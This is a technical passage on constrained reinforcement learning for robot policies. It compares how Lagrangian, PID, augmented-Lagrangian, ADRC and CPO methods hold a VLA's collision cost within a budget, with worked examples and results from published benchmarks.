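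In the two-policy example, the mixture meets the budget exactly, but a developer who stops training at a random moment has a 20% chance of getting a policy at five times the budget and an 80% chance of getting a safe one that earns less return. Lu and colleagues show similar behaviour on a problem with two actions, where a standard primal-dual method keeps oscillating.

Robot developers normally deploy one checkpoint, partly because storing the mixture is impractical. A policy with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at two bytes each, so saving a copy for each of SafeVLA's roughly 3,660 batches would take about 51 TB. Averaging the copies' parameters into one network would save space, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to an average of policies, not of parameters. The averaged network might behave like none of the originals.

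Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that averages can hide both oscillation and overshoot. They also find little reassurance in proofs of eventual convergence, since the policy can oscillate for any finite length of time first. Their modified algorithms come with guarantees for the final policy, and Lu and colleagues later proved such guarantees under weaker assumptions. Lu and colleagues' best bound for a simple primal-dual method grows as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error, so a tenfold smaller error could take about 3,200 times as many policy-gradient evaluations. These results cover policies stored as tables or built from fixed features in a simple way, so they don't extend to a VLA trained with PPO.

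### What a zero duality gap guarantees

A zero duality gap means that minimizing over the multiplier gives the best return within the budget, as it did for the table-clearing robot. Altman proved that the gap is zero for countable states, and Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved it for continuous ones in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. The later theorem requires bounded rewards and costs and at least one policy that stays strictly under the budget. It holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy, because any weighted average of two policies' (return, cost) pairs is the return and cost of some policy.

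The theorem concerns the optimal value, not the policy a developer needs. In the hurrying-robot example, minimizing over the multiplier gives λ = 0.05 and a value of 0.6, which is the best return within the budget. But at that multiplier, always hurrying has the same Lagrangian value as the correct mixture, so the policy can still have a cost of 10 even though the duality gap is zero and the multiplier is optimal.

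Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks that can approximate any policy closely. The remaining gap is proportional to the approximation error divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so a γ of 0.99 multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledge that many networks don't qualify because they output only an average action and sometimes a variance. This matters when a robot can go around a vase on either side, since the average of the two paths goes through the vase.

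Their convergence theorem also assumes that, for every multiplier, policy training gets within a fixed distance of the best possible Lagrangian. The theorem bounds how close the minimized value comes to the true optimum, but not how far the final policy exceeds its budget. SafeVLA makes only four passes over a batch before the multiplier can change again, which is far from solving the policy problem for each multiplier. Proofs for methods that alternate policy and multiplier updates usually assume that the multiplier moves much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that with a slow multiplier, training may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

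### What makes the swings worse for robots

A pretrained policy often starts far over its cost budget. The multiplier can then grow so large that it takes many updates to bring back down, a problem called windup. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) warns that the accumulated violation rises rapidly when the budget is tight and the initial policy is unsafe.

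The effect could be large under SafeVLA's published formula and settings. If the cost falls in a straight line from 11.60 to the budget of 2.32 over 100 updates, the multiplier gains about 16, so cost has 94% of the weight when the policy first meets the budget. If the cost then stays at 1.85, the multiplier falls by only about 0.016 per update and needs nearly 1,000 updates, or about 4 million steps, to return to its starting value. That is more than a quarter of the training run, and the reward has little influence for much of that time.

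The multiplier rises faster than it falls because costs can't be negative. A policy can exceed a budget of 2.32 collisions by 10 or 20, but it can never be more than 2.32 below it. Even if the robot stopped colliding, it would take 200 updates to undo the rise. The multiplier is therefore especially prone to windup when the budget is tight.

Adam's smaller steps reduce the problem but don't remove it. In the scenario above, Adam with its usual settings would raise the multiplier to only about 2. But Adam scales each step by the typical size of past violations, so large early violations also shrink the later downward steps. By a rough calculation, the multiplier would still need around 400 updates to come back down.

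Limits on each policy step add to windup. PPO's clip, a low learning rate and a cap on the gradient protect the pretrained policy, but they also slow its response to the penalty, so the multiplier keeps accumulating the violation. Dividing the loss by 1 + λ also limits the response, because once the multiplier reaches 16, doubling it raises the weight on cost only from 94% to 97%. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes the industrial equivalent, in which the controller keeps adding up the error after a valve or motor has reached its limit.

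Long episodes delay the measurement because an episode's total cost is known only when it ends. SafeVLA collects 128 steps per environment in each batch, so a 500-step episode would span about four batches, and its total cost would partly reflect older policies. In the spring example, a delay of T time units reduces the friction by roughly αT. With a = 1 and α = 4, a delay of about a quarter of a unit is enough to keep the swings from dying out.

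Long episodes also make the estimates noisier, because fewer episodes finish in each batch. If 32 environments run 500-step episodes, about eight finish per batch. Even if collisions occurred independently at an average of 2.32 per episode, the batch average would typically be off by about 0.5, which is as large as the gap between SafeVLA's budget and its measured test cost of 1.85. Real collisions often come in clusters, as when a robot gets stuck against a wall, and this makes the error larger. A slow multiplier averages out much of this noise but lags behind changes in the cost, while a fast one passes the noise on to the policy.

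Rare costs are the hardest case because the multiplier drifts down between accidents. The policy may then relearn a risky shortcut before the next accident raises the penalty. Averaging the cost over many batches gives a better estimate but adds more delay.

Not every run has to oscillate. SafeVLA's training cost reportedly fell below its limit and stayed there. PID control, which adds terms that react to the current violation and its trend, can reduce the swings.

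### Violations in training and after deployment

Collisions during training need to be measured separately from collisions by the finished robot. Stooke and colleagues add up the excess cost over all training updates, because they want the robot to stay within its budget while it learns. This measure is right for a robot learning in a real kitchen, where every overshoot could break something. In a simulator, an overshoot matters only if it wastes training time or makes the final policy worse, and a run with many early violations can still end with a safe policy.

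A run can also meet its budget on average but end on a checkpoint that exceeds it. The multiplier normally stops acting on the policy when training ends, so nothing corrects the violation. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating the multiplier during deployment and to train the policy to respond to it. Their guarantee covers the long-run average, so the robot may still alternate between breaking the limit and making up for it. This is reasonable for a robot that patrols several regions, but much less so for one that handles knives.

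The most direct evidence of a fixed checkpoint's safety is its average cost over many new episodes. If collisions are independent and the true cost is 1.85, as reported for SafeVLA, an average over 32 episodes would typically be off by about 0.25, and an average over 200 episodes by about 0.1. Developers who keep the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost should test it again on fresh episodes, because some of its apparent safety will be luck, and an oscillating run gives them many chances to pick a lucky checkpoint.

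## Do PID control and other multiplier rules fix the instability?

The plain multiplier rule oscillates because it reacts only to the running total of past violations. Stooke and colleagues add two faster signals, the size of the current violation and the latest rise in cost. The resulting rule, called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, damps the oscillations on small simulated robots that learn from scratch, but SafeVLA's results show no consistent benefit for a pretrained VLA.

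### The PID rule

At each update, the rule compares the measured cost C with the budget d and with the previous cost:

Δ = C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, C − previous C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Here Δ is the current violation, I is the accumulated violation and D is the latest rise in cost. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed weights that the designer chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the plain rule, with K_I as the multiplier's learning rate.

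The proportional term reacts immediately. Suppose K_P is 0.1 and a policy's cost is 11.60 against SafeVLA's object-search budget of 2.32. The proportional term adds 0.93 to the multiplier at once, while the plain rule at SafeVLA's learning rate needs about three updates to add as much. The term also shrinks to zero as the cost returns to the budget, which is when the plain multiplier peaks.

For the same reason, the proportional term can't hold the cost at the budget by itself. If the task rewards violations, some violation has to remain to keep the multiplier above zero. The integral term removes this violation by growing until none is left.

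The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still under budget. The term cannot go below zero, so it never weakens the penalty when the cost falls. A pretrained policy that starts over budget therefore gets little help from it at first, because the policy's cost is mostly falling. The algorithm as printed also sets the previous cost to zero at the start, so the first update wrongly treats a policy's cost of 11.60 as a rise of 11.60. Initializing the previous cost to the policy's measured cost avoids this.

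The proportional and derivative terms pass more noise to the multiplier than the integral term does. With eight finished episodes per batch, the measured cost can easily be off by 0.5. At a K_P of 1, that error moves the multiplier by 0.5, compared with 0.018 under the plain rule at SafeVLA's learning rate. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional signal with a moving average that keeps 95% of its old value at each update. This cuts independent noise to about a sixth, but the average lags by about 19 updates. They compute the derivative from costs 15 updates apart.

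PID control reduces windup only indirectly, by bringing the cost down sooner. If the integral part has already reached 16 and the cost then settles at 1.85, a K_P of 1 subtracts only 0.47 from the multiplier. Even if the robot never collided, it would subtract only 2.32. A pretrained policy far over budget may therefore also need a small K_I or an upper limit on the multiplier.

### Adding friction to the spring

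In the spring example, x is the cost in excess of the budget. A proportional gain β changes the multiplier's equation to λ′ = αx + βx′, and the combined equation becomes

x″ + (a + β)x′ + αx = 0

The gain β adds directly to the friction a, so the damping ratio becomes (a + β)/(2√α). With a = 1 and α = 4, a gain of 3 raises the ratio from 0.25 to 1. The table also gives results for the case where each update covers 0.3 units of time and the policy step uses the old multiplier.

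| Proportional gain | Damping ratio | Overshoot from x = 1 | Behaviour in steps of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 44% | swings grow by 3% per update |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5% | error shrinks by about 60% per update |
| 10 | 2.75 | none | error changes sign and more than doubles |

At a gain of 3, the multiplier starts at 3, when the violation is largest, and falls to 1.14 by the time x reaches zero, compared with 2.25 under the plain rule. The small remaining overshoot comes from the strong initial push. At a gain of 10, the continuous system is very stable, but the discrete one overcorrects after each measurement and diverges. With these step sizes, the discrete system is stable only up to a gain of about 6.

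The proportional term also helps where the objective supplies no friction of its own. In the two-policy example, the probability p of hurrying oscillated around 0.2 forever. A proportional gain changes its equation to

p″ + 100βp′ + 100α(p − 0.2) = 0

With α = 0.001, a gain of only 0.006 is enough for a damping ratio of 1. But the policy has to be able to mix hurrying and caution gradually. If the network flips from one to the other, this gain would not stop the flipping.

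For a network with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues derive the extra friction as β∇g∇gᵀ, where g is the cost minus the budget. This matrix never speeds up the system, but it slows only movement that changes the cost.

If we drop the maximum from the derivative term, a derivative gain of γ turns the spring equation into (1 + γ)x″ + ax′ + αx = 0, which describes the same spring with a heavier weight. A gain of 3 halves the damping ratio, from 0.25 to 0.125. The heavier weight slows a rising cost, but it doesn't make oscillations die out. Stooke and colleagues also warn that derivative control may be prone to instability.

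### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on four Safety Gym tasks. The robots ranged from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints and had to reach goals or press buttons in an arena with randomly placed hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost budgets ranged from 25 to 200. All policies started from random parameters and trained with PPO on batches of about 13,300 steps.

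The main experiment varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude, with proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1. Each setting had four runs. The measure of safety was the total excess cost over all training updates.

Adding the proportional term lowered the total excess cost on all four tasks for integral gains below 0.1. Above that, the integral term was fast enough to dominate. On the four-legged goal task, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise at integral gains above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high until the gain reached about 0.1. Some of these runs combined high return with low excess cost, which no run without the proportional term matched. A wide range of integral gains therefore worked, at least with one budget.

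The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the four-legged button task and slowed the cost's approach to the budget. In two more tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the budget during training, from 10 to 35 on one task and from 50 to 100 on another. Derivative control made the cost rise more gradually to the new level.

These results are good evidence that PID control damps oscillations when robot policies are trained from scratch. They are weaker evidence that it would help a VLA that starts far over budget, because the derivative term is then mostly inactive and windup is a bigger risk.

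### Removing the effect of reward scale

Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct multiplier 10 times as large. To get the same training behaviour, a designer would have to multiply all three PID gains by 10. The balance between reward and cost can also shift within a run as their gradients change in size.

Stooke and colleagues address this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. The policy then follows

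(1 − u)∇J − u (‖∇J‖ / ‖∇C‖) ∇C, where u = λ/(1 + λ)

Rescaling makes reward and cost contribute equally at a multiplier of 1, whatever their units. The test used rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 on the point robot's goal task. The runs had nearly identical costs and returns with rescaling but behaved very differently without it, as if the gains had changed by a factor of 10.

This rescaling could help when one set of gains must work for several robot tasks with different rewards. It may work less well once collisions are rare, because the measured cost gradient is then mostly noise, which the rescaling amplifies to full magnitude.

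### A quadratic penalty does almost the same thing

The augmented Lagrangian method keeps the plain multiplier but adds a penalty of (c/2)(C − d)² to the training loss. Differentiating the penalty gives the cost gradient a total weight of

max(0, λ + c(C − d))

The maximum with zero applies because the budget is an upper limit. The constant c has the same effect as the proportional gain, so c = 3 also raises the spring's damping ratio to 1.

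With exact costs and the same gains, the penalty method and Stooke and colleagues' multiplier update the policy identically. Stooke and colleagues criticize the penalty for adding a curvature term to the damping, which could make the system less stable, but the proportional part of their own multiplier adds the same curvature. In practice, the two methods can smooth the cost differently. Many augmented Lagrangian methods also use the penalty coefficient c as the multiplier's step size, so the two can't be tuned separately.

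Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, combine the quadratic penalty with a network that outputs a different multiplier for each state. Such a network could penalize movement near a stove without making the robot overly cautious in an empty hallway. They argue that the network also oscillates more than a single multiplier does, because raising the multiplier in one dangerous state can raise it in safe states nearby, and later training can erase high multipliers that are still needed. They add the quadratic penalty to reduce this oscillation. They also criticize PID control for its extra settings and lack of theoretical guarantees, and say it often does no better than the plain multiplier rule in practice.

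### Lowering the target gradually

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) is another technique from engineering. Zhang and colleagues use it to change both the target and the multiplier rule. Instead of demanding the final budget immediately, they start the target r at the policy's current cost and lower it smoothly. If the cost is initially steady at C₀, the target after t updates is

r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

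where k sets the speed. With a starting cost of 11.60, a budget of 2.32 and k = 0.1, the target is 9.15 after 10 updates and 2.70 after 50. The rule accumulates only the cost above this moving target, so a policy that keeps up with it builds up no windup at all. The price is that the rule tolerates more violations early on, which is acceptable in a simulator.

The second part, called an observer, estimates how much of the cost's movement comes from noise and policy changes, and corrects the multiplier for that movement. This correction expands into proportional, integral and derivative terms, so the method is PID control around a moving target, with gains that depend on each other. The software also uses the measured costs to adjust the observer's gain during training.

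Zhang and colleagues compared the plain, PID and ADRC rules on two tasks, a car that pushes an object and a race car that drives to goals, using four training algorithms. ADRC had the lowest violation rate in all eight combinations of task and algorithm, and PID had a lower rate than the plain rule in seven. With PPO on the race-car task, the average violation rate over five runs was 81% for the plain rule, 72% for PID and 47% for ADRC, with standard deviations of around 20 percentage points. With two other algorithms on the same task, the rates for all three rules were within about four points of each other.

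An ablation with PPO on the race-car task suggests that both parts of the method matter. The full method's violation rate was 33%, compared with 65% without the moving target, 54% without the observer gain, and 79% for PID control.

Zhang and colleagues' ADRC results still depend on the settings, although they present the method as a way to avoid delicate tuning. Changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. All the values they tried still did better than their PID baseline. The moving target seems particularly well suited to a pretrained policy that starts far over budget.

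### Computing a new multiplier for every batch

Structural Dual Adaptation drops the running total. For each batch, Yu and colleagues find the multiplier between 0 and a maximum that minimizes

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

R and C are the reward and cost of an individual episode. c is the average cost, and E is the average over the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly the first term favours episodes with a high penalized return. The last term prevents the multiplier from jumping between its extremes, and a smaller β makes the multiplier respond more gently.

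Between those extremes, the solution is

λ = β(c + m − d)

where m is a second average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high R − λC. If every episode costs the same, m equals c, and the multiplier turns on once the cost passes half the budget. With SafeVLA's budget of 2.32 and Yu and colleagues' β of 0.1, it would be 0.23 at a cost of 2.32 and 2.09 at a cost of 11.60. It can't wind up, because it has no memory. But it also has no integral term to bring the cost exactly to the budget, and their theory gives the exact optimum only for a β that depends on the unknown optimal multiplier.

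They tested the method on HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks with first-person camera images and three difficulty levels each. It met the average-cost budget in all 18 settings and had the highest reward among the methods that did so. It often left much of the budget unused, as expected from its early start. For example, on the easiest level of Armament Burden, it had a cost of 12.80 against a budget of 50, but earned more than twice PID's reward.

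In the same results, PID control earned more reward than the plain rule in all 18 settings. It met the budget in 9 of them, compared with 3 for the plain rule. It never exceeded the budget by more than about 5%, whereas the plain rule's worst cost was almost twice its budget. These policies learned from images, so they are closer to VLAs than the Safety Gym robots are, but they weren't large pretrained models.

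Yu and colleagues measured stability during training on two simulated walking tasks, but compared results only against the plain rule. On the Ant task, the share of updates over budget fell from 38.7% to 6.7%, while the average change in the multiplier per update grew more than tenfold. Cost can therefore stay steady while the multiplier varies widely, and a smooth multiplier curve alone is weak evidence of safe training.

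### Several budgets at once

PID gains that work for one budget may fail when several costs interact. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, trained a simulated ball to follow a circle while staying inside a boundary and keeping its speed between a lower and an upper limit. Each of these three constraints had its own PID multiplier. If the ball slows down to meet the upper limit, it can fall below the lower one, whose multiplier then pushes the speed back up.

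They tried 30 combinations of gains, with integral gains from 0.0001 to 1, and ran each combination five times. Only a narrow range of gains, including an integral gain of 0.001, kept the costs fairly steadily near their limits. This range was much smaller than the workable range in Stooke and colleagues' single-budget experiments.

The evidence comes from one task, and each plotted curve averages over all values of the other two gains, so the plots could fail to show a good combination. Tuning was difficult even though the runs also used a method to reduce conflicts between the constraints' gradients. Gains chosen for a single total cost may need retuning for a robot with separate budgets for stoves, glassware and corners.

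### PID control on a vision-language-action model

In SafeVLA's appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare the plain multiplier rule with PID and augmented Lagrangian versions on three simulated household tasks. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average cumulative cost per episode.

| Multiplier rule | Object search | Pick-up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.5%, 1.854 | 92.8%, 0.372 | 63.7%, 8.084 |
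| PID | 85.9%, 1.64 | 86.2%, 2.27 | 63.5%, 8.29 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 84.9%, 3.33 | 92.8%, 1.65 | 67.3%, 7.99 |

PID control had a slightly lower cost than the plain rule on object search, but on pick-up its cost was six times as high and its success rate was 6.6 percentage points lower. The fetch result is unclear because another table in SafeVLA gives the plain rule's cost as 8.984, which is higher than PID's. The augmented version did best on fetch and worst on object search, where its cost was 44% over the budget.

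Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. If collisions are independent, two equally safe policies tested on 200 episodes each would typically differ by about 0.13 on object search, and PID's advantage there was 0.21. The pick-up gap is far too large to be explained by chance in the test episodes, but it could still come from differences between training runs, since the table gives one result per rule and no spread across runs.

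Neither rule held the pick-up cost near the budget, which would be about 1.4 if set at 20% of FLaRe's test cost. The plain policy's cost was about a quarter of that budget, and the PID policy's was about 60% above it. The lower cost therefore doesn't show that the plain rule controlled cost better. The plain policy was still the better one to deploy because it was safer and more successful.

The choice of gains could explain PID's poor result on pick-up, but SafeVLA's list of training settings doesn't include the gains. The augmented version should behave much like PID control with equivalent gains, so the large differences between the two probably come more from their settings or chance than from the methods themselves.

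The comparison covers only finished policies, so it doesn't show whether PID control damps oscillations in a VLA. Zhang and colleagues show training curves only for the plain rule on object search. That run was already stable, so PID control had little to improve. A direct test would start each rule from the same pretrained policy, repeat the runs with several random seeds, and compare the total excess cost and the share of checkpoints over budget. The test would be most informative with faster multiplier updates or fewer episodes per batch, because the plain rule is more likely to oscillate under those conditions.

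## Can constrained policy optimization replace the learned multiplier?

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of adjusting the previous one. This removes windup, because past violations no longer affect the multiplier. In its first experiments, CPO held costs closer to the budget than a learned multiplier did, but later tests on small simulated robots show no consistent advantage over Lagrangian PPO. CPO updates also take much more computation, which matters most for a network as large as a VLA.

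### How one CPO update works

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* to keep a policy near its budget throughout training, not just at the end. Each update stays inside a trust region, which limits how far the new policy may move from the policy that collected the data. They limit the average KL divergence between the two policies to δ = 0.01. In one update, a policy that turns left half the time could move to turning left about 57% of the time.

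Within the trust region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost meets the budget. It makes both predictions from the advantages in the latest batch. Solving this problem exactly for a neural network would take too long, so CPO simplifies it. For a small parameter change x, return and cost change almost linearly. The KL divergence changes almost quadratically, because both the divergence and its slope are zero at the current policy. The simplified problem is

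maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g is the gradient of the return, b is the gradient of the cost, and c is the current cost minus the budget. H is the Fisher information matrix, which converts parameter changes into KL divergence. The solution is

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − λb)

where λ is the multiplier on cost and μ sets the length of the step. When the budget limits the step, the multiplier is

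λ = (gᵀH⁻¹b + μc) / (bᵀH⁻¹b)

If the policy is exactly on budget, c is zero and the remaining term is the penalty that holds the cost steady. CPO computes this penalty directly from the gradients. The term with c adjusts the penalty for the current violation, much like the proportional term in PID control.

An example robot with two parameters, speed and grip, shows how the multiplier changes. Raising speed increases return and cost equally, and improving grip increases only return, so the return gradient is g = (1, 1) and the cost gradient is b = (1, 0). H is the identity matrix, and the trust region allows a step of length 0.5.

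| Cost relative to budget | Multiplier | Change in speed | Change in grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 under | 0 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| 0.3 under | 0.25 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| on budget | 1 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 0.3 over | 1.75 | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| 0.6 over | none | −0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, no step inside the trust region brings the cost within the budget. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows, regardless of the effect on reward.

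The linear and quadratic approximations can be wrong, so CPO checks every proposed step against the batch. If the predicted cost or the KL divergence is too high, a backtracking line search shortens the step and checks again.

A pretrained VLA that starts far over budget would probably begin with a series of recovery steps. The trust region limits the size of each step but not the total change, so the policy could lose some of its task skills. A KL anchor, which penalizes distance from the pretrained policy, might help preserve those skills.

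Calculating the multiplier from scratch each time also makes it sensitive to noise. Achiam and colleagues used batches of 100,000 steps for their four-legged robot, or about 200 full-length episodes. SafeVLA's batches would hold only about eight episodes of that length. With batches of 100,000 steps, SafeVLA's training run would allow only 150 updates.

### How strong is the safety guarantee?

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the new policy's expected discounted cost:

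C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here d is the budget, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any situation. One update can exceed the budget by at most the second term.

With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this term is about 5,600ε. Even if ε were only 0.01, the bound would allow an excess of 56, while the budgets in their experiments were 10 or less. With SafeVLA's γ of 0.99 and the same δ and ε, the allowed excess would be 14, or six times SafeVLA's budget. Reducing that excess to 0.1 would require a KL limit δ of about 0.0000005, which is 20,000 times smaller than the original 0.01 and would leave training hardly able to progress.

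Actual violations are usually far below this worst case, but the proof also assumes that CPO solves the original problem exactly. In practice, CPO estimates the gradients from samples, linearizes the cost, and only approximates H⁻¹. On the more complex robots, CPO took unsafe steps when the cost advantages gave too much weight to distant events, because it then overestimated how strongly a policy change would affect the cost. Lowering the decay factor for cost advantages from 1 to 0.5 fixed this.

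Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin. A second network predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, within 20 steps for the larger robots, and CPO adds this probability to the cost. The margin offset almost all of the approximation error, though CPO came close to its cost limit even without it.

*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) changes the distance measure so that the trust region contains only safe policies. In theory this guarantees that the policy stays within budget throughout training, but the algorithm still has to estimate from samples which policies are safe.

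These guarantees matter most when a robot learns in the real world. SafeVLA trains in a simulator, so CPO would be worth using there only if it produced a better final policy or needed less tuning.

### The first comparison with a learned multiplier

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a point robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. The robots either ran in a circle while staying inside a narrow zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. The learned-multiplier baseline used equivalent trust-region steps, so the main difference was how each method set the multiplier.

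CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit in every environment, while the baseline often over- or undercorrected. On the four-legged circle task, the baseline roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run at around iteration 350. The cost then spiked because the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 on the point robot's tasks prevented violations but could sharply reduce the return.

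The learned-multiplier baseline was fairly weak by current standards, since Achiam and colleagues tried only two multiplier learning rates, 0.001 and 0.01, and PID control for multipliers came later. The experiment shows that CPO can avoid the lag of a plain multiplier, but it doesn't show that CPO beats a well-tuned one.

### What CPO would cost at 7 billion parameters

For a policy with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries and take up about 200 exabytes. CPO avoids building this matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b iteratively, multiplying H by a single vector in each iteration. Software can compute this Fisher-vector product by differentiating the KL divergence twice, which takes roughly as much compute as two ordinary gradient computations.

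The table gives a rough estimate of the work per batch. It assumes ten conjugate-gradient iterations for each of the two vectors and up to ten line-search checks. Ten iterations is a common choice for small networks. One unit is the work of computing one gradient over the whole batch.

| Part of the update | Units of work |
|---|---|
| Reward and cost gradients | 2 |
| 20 Fisher-vector products | 40 |
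| Ten line-search checks | 3 |
| CPO total | 45 |
| One first-order pass | 1 |
| SafeVLA's four passes | 4 |

A CPO update would take about 11 times as much computation as SafeVLA's PPO update. Total training time would grow by less, because both methods also have to run the simulator. Computing the Fisher-vector products on a random tenth of the batch would reduce the update's total to about 9 units but make H noisier.

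Memory is a second obstacle. At four bytes per parameter, one vector as large as the network takes 28 GB. CPO needs about seven such vectors besides the parameters: the two gradients, the first conjugate-gradient solution, and four working vectors for computing the second solution. These take 196 GB, compared with 84 GB for a gradient and Adam's two running averages. CPO also differentiates twice, which requires more memory for intermediate results and isn't supported by some fast attention routines.

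Training only adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen network, would nearly eliminate the extra storage. With 50 million trainable parameters, all seven vectors would fit in 1.4 GB. But every Fisher-vector product would still have to pass through the full network. Adapters also reduce the computation needed for first-order updates, so CPO would still need roughly 11 times as much.

Giving each of SafeVLA's five kinds of accident its own budget would increase the number of conjugate-gradient solutions CPO needs per update from two to six. Lim and Yoo warn that the calculation becomes numerically unstable when the gradients of different costs are nearly parallel, as they might be for corner and blind-spot collisions. Their method combines nearly parallel directions when it builds the coordinates for the update, and it skips any budget that a single step cannot break.

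Problems other than compute use could also appear at this scale. The largest policy network in the original CPO experiments had only about 9,000 parameters, so those results don't show whether ten iterations or a KL limit of 0.01 would work for a VLA.

### Cheaper methods that keep part of CPO

Several first-order methods keep the constrained local update but avoid the Fisher matrix. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) first solves the local problem for the action probabilities instead of the network's parameters. The solution raises the probability of actions with a high reward advantage and lowers it for costly ones. FOCOPS then uses ordinary gradient steps to train the network to match these probabilities. Constrained Update Projection (CUP) first improves the return and then moves the policy back towards the budget. Both methods still use a learned multiplier,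 which can lag behind the cost.

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) has no learned multiplier. It combines PPO's clipped objective with a fixed penalty on the predicted cost above the budget. This differs from a fixed penalty on all cost. Take the robot that can hurry (return 1.0, cost 10) or go carefully (return 0.5, cost 0) with a budget of 2. If it hurries with probability p and the penalty weight is k, the objective is

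0.5 + 0.5p − k max(0, 10p − 2)

For any k above 0.05, the best choice is p = 0.2, the mixture that no fixed penalty on total cost could single out. But the designer doesn't know the threshold for k in advance. A large k is safe in theory but makes training erratic. At k = 1, the objective rises with p at a slope of 0.5 below the budget and falls at a slope of 9.5 above it, so small errors in the measured cost can cause large changes in the update.

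Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), which Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) introduced in *CSPO*, keeps both the learned multiplier and PPO's clipping. It clips the cost term with a maximum. Its new part is a correction that acts only while the policy exceeds its budget:

effective multiplier = λ + α max(0, c) / ‖b‖²

Here c is again the violation and b the cost gradient. The division by ‖b‖² comes from the shortest parameter change that would return the policy to its budget. If the cost is 0.3 over budget, that change has length 0.3 when the gradient has length 1, but only 0.15 when the gradient has length 2. A quadratic penalty with a fixed weight would push twice as hard in the second case, while CSPO pushes half as hard, in line with the shorter distance. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the violation the correction is meant to remove.

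This is close to CPO's geometry, except that CSPO measures distance in the network's parameters rather than in changes to its behaviour. CSPO needs only one extra gradient computation per batch. It could still work poorly when accidents are rare, because noise makes the measured gradient longer, which weakens the correction. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that sparse costs can make the scaling less effective.

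### Results on navigation and walking tasks

Belouadah and colleagues compared these methods on nine simulated walking and navigation tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and five runs per method. The table covers the four navigation tasks. Each cell shows the return, then the cost. Both are averages over the middle half of the results from the last 100 rounds of training.

| Task | Lagrangian PPO | CPO | CSPO |
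|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 0.52, 25.8 | 0.85, 33.3 | 0.70, 23.4 |
| Car, goals | 27.70, 26.8 | 26.67, 27.4 | 27.11, 24.0 |
| Point, buttons | 9.05, 24.1 | 7.02, 25.0 | 10.15, 24.4 |
| Point, goals | 21.78, 22.0 | 22.58, 26.9 | 23.79, 23.7 |

CPO exceeded the budget on three of the four tasks, by as much as 33%, while Lagrangian PPO exceeded it on two, by at most 7%. On the four-legged and humanoid walking tasks, CPO stayed well below the budget, with costs under 20, but its reward was 2–3% lower than Lagrangian PPO's. The method from *Embedding Safety into RL* exceeded the budget on three navigation tasks despite its theoretical guarantee.

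CSPO met the budget on all four navigation tasks, though its advantage in return was often small. FOCOPS did better on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, with a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, compared with 2,008 at 15.5 for CSPO. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for walking and 0.3 for navigation, so a new robot might need its own value.

They also cite the Safety Gym benchmark by Ray and colleagues as evidence that simpler first-order methods can match or outperform second-order ones such as CPO. Their own navigation results also suggest this.

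### The FormulaOne tests

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained a simulated race car on a walled track. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, each step in contact with a wall or barrier added 1 to the cost, and the cost budget was 25. One level had 200 barriers scattered over two parts of the track, and the other had most of them near checkpoints. The table gives each method's average cost near the end of training, over three runs.

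| Method | Scattered barriers | Barriers near checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 217.0 | 269.2 |
| P3O | 133.0 | 58.7 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 67.9 | 55.8 |
| CUP | 46.9 | 33.0 |
| FOCOPS | 45.1 | 27.6 |
| CPO | 35.7 | 36.1 |

Every method in the table exceeded the budget on both levels. CPO did better than Lagrangian PPO, but P3O reached more than five times the budget on the level with scattered barriers. P3O's average return there was only 0.04, so it wasn't trading safety for progress.

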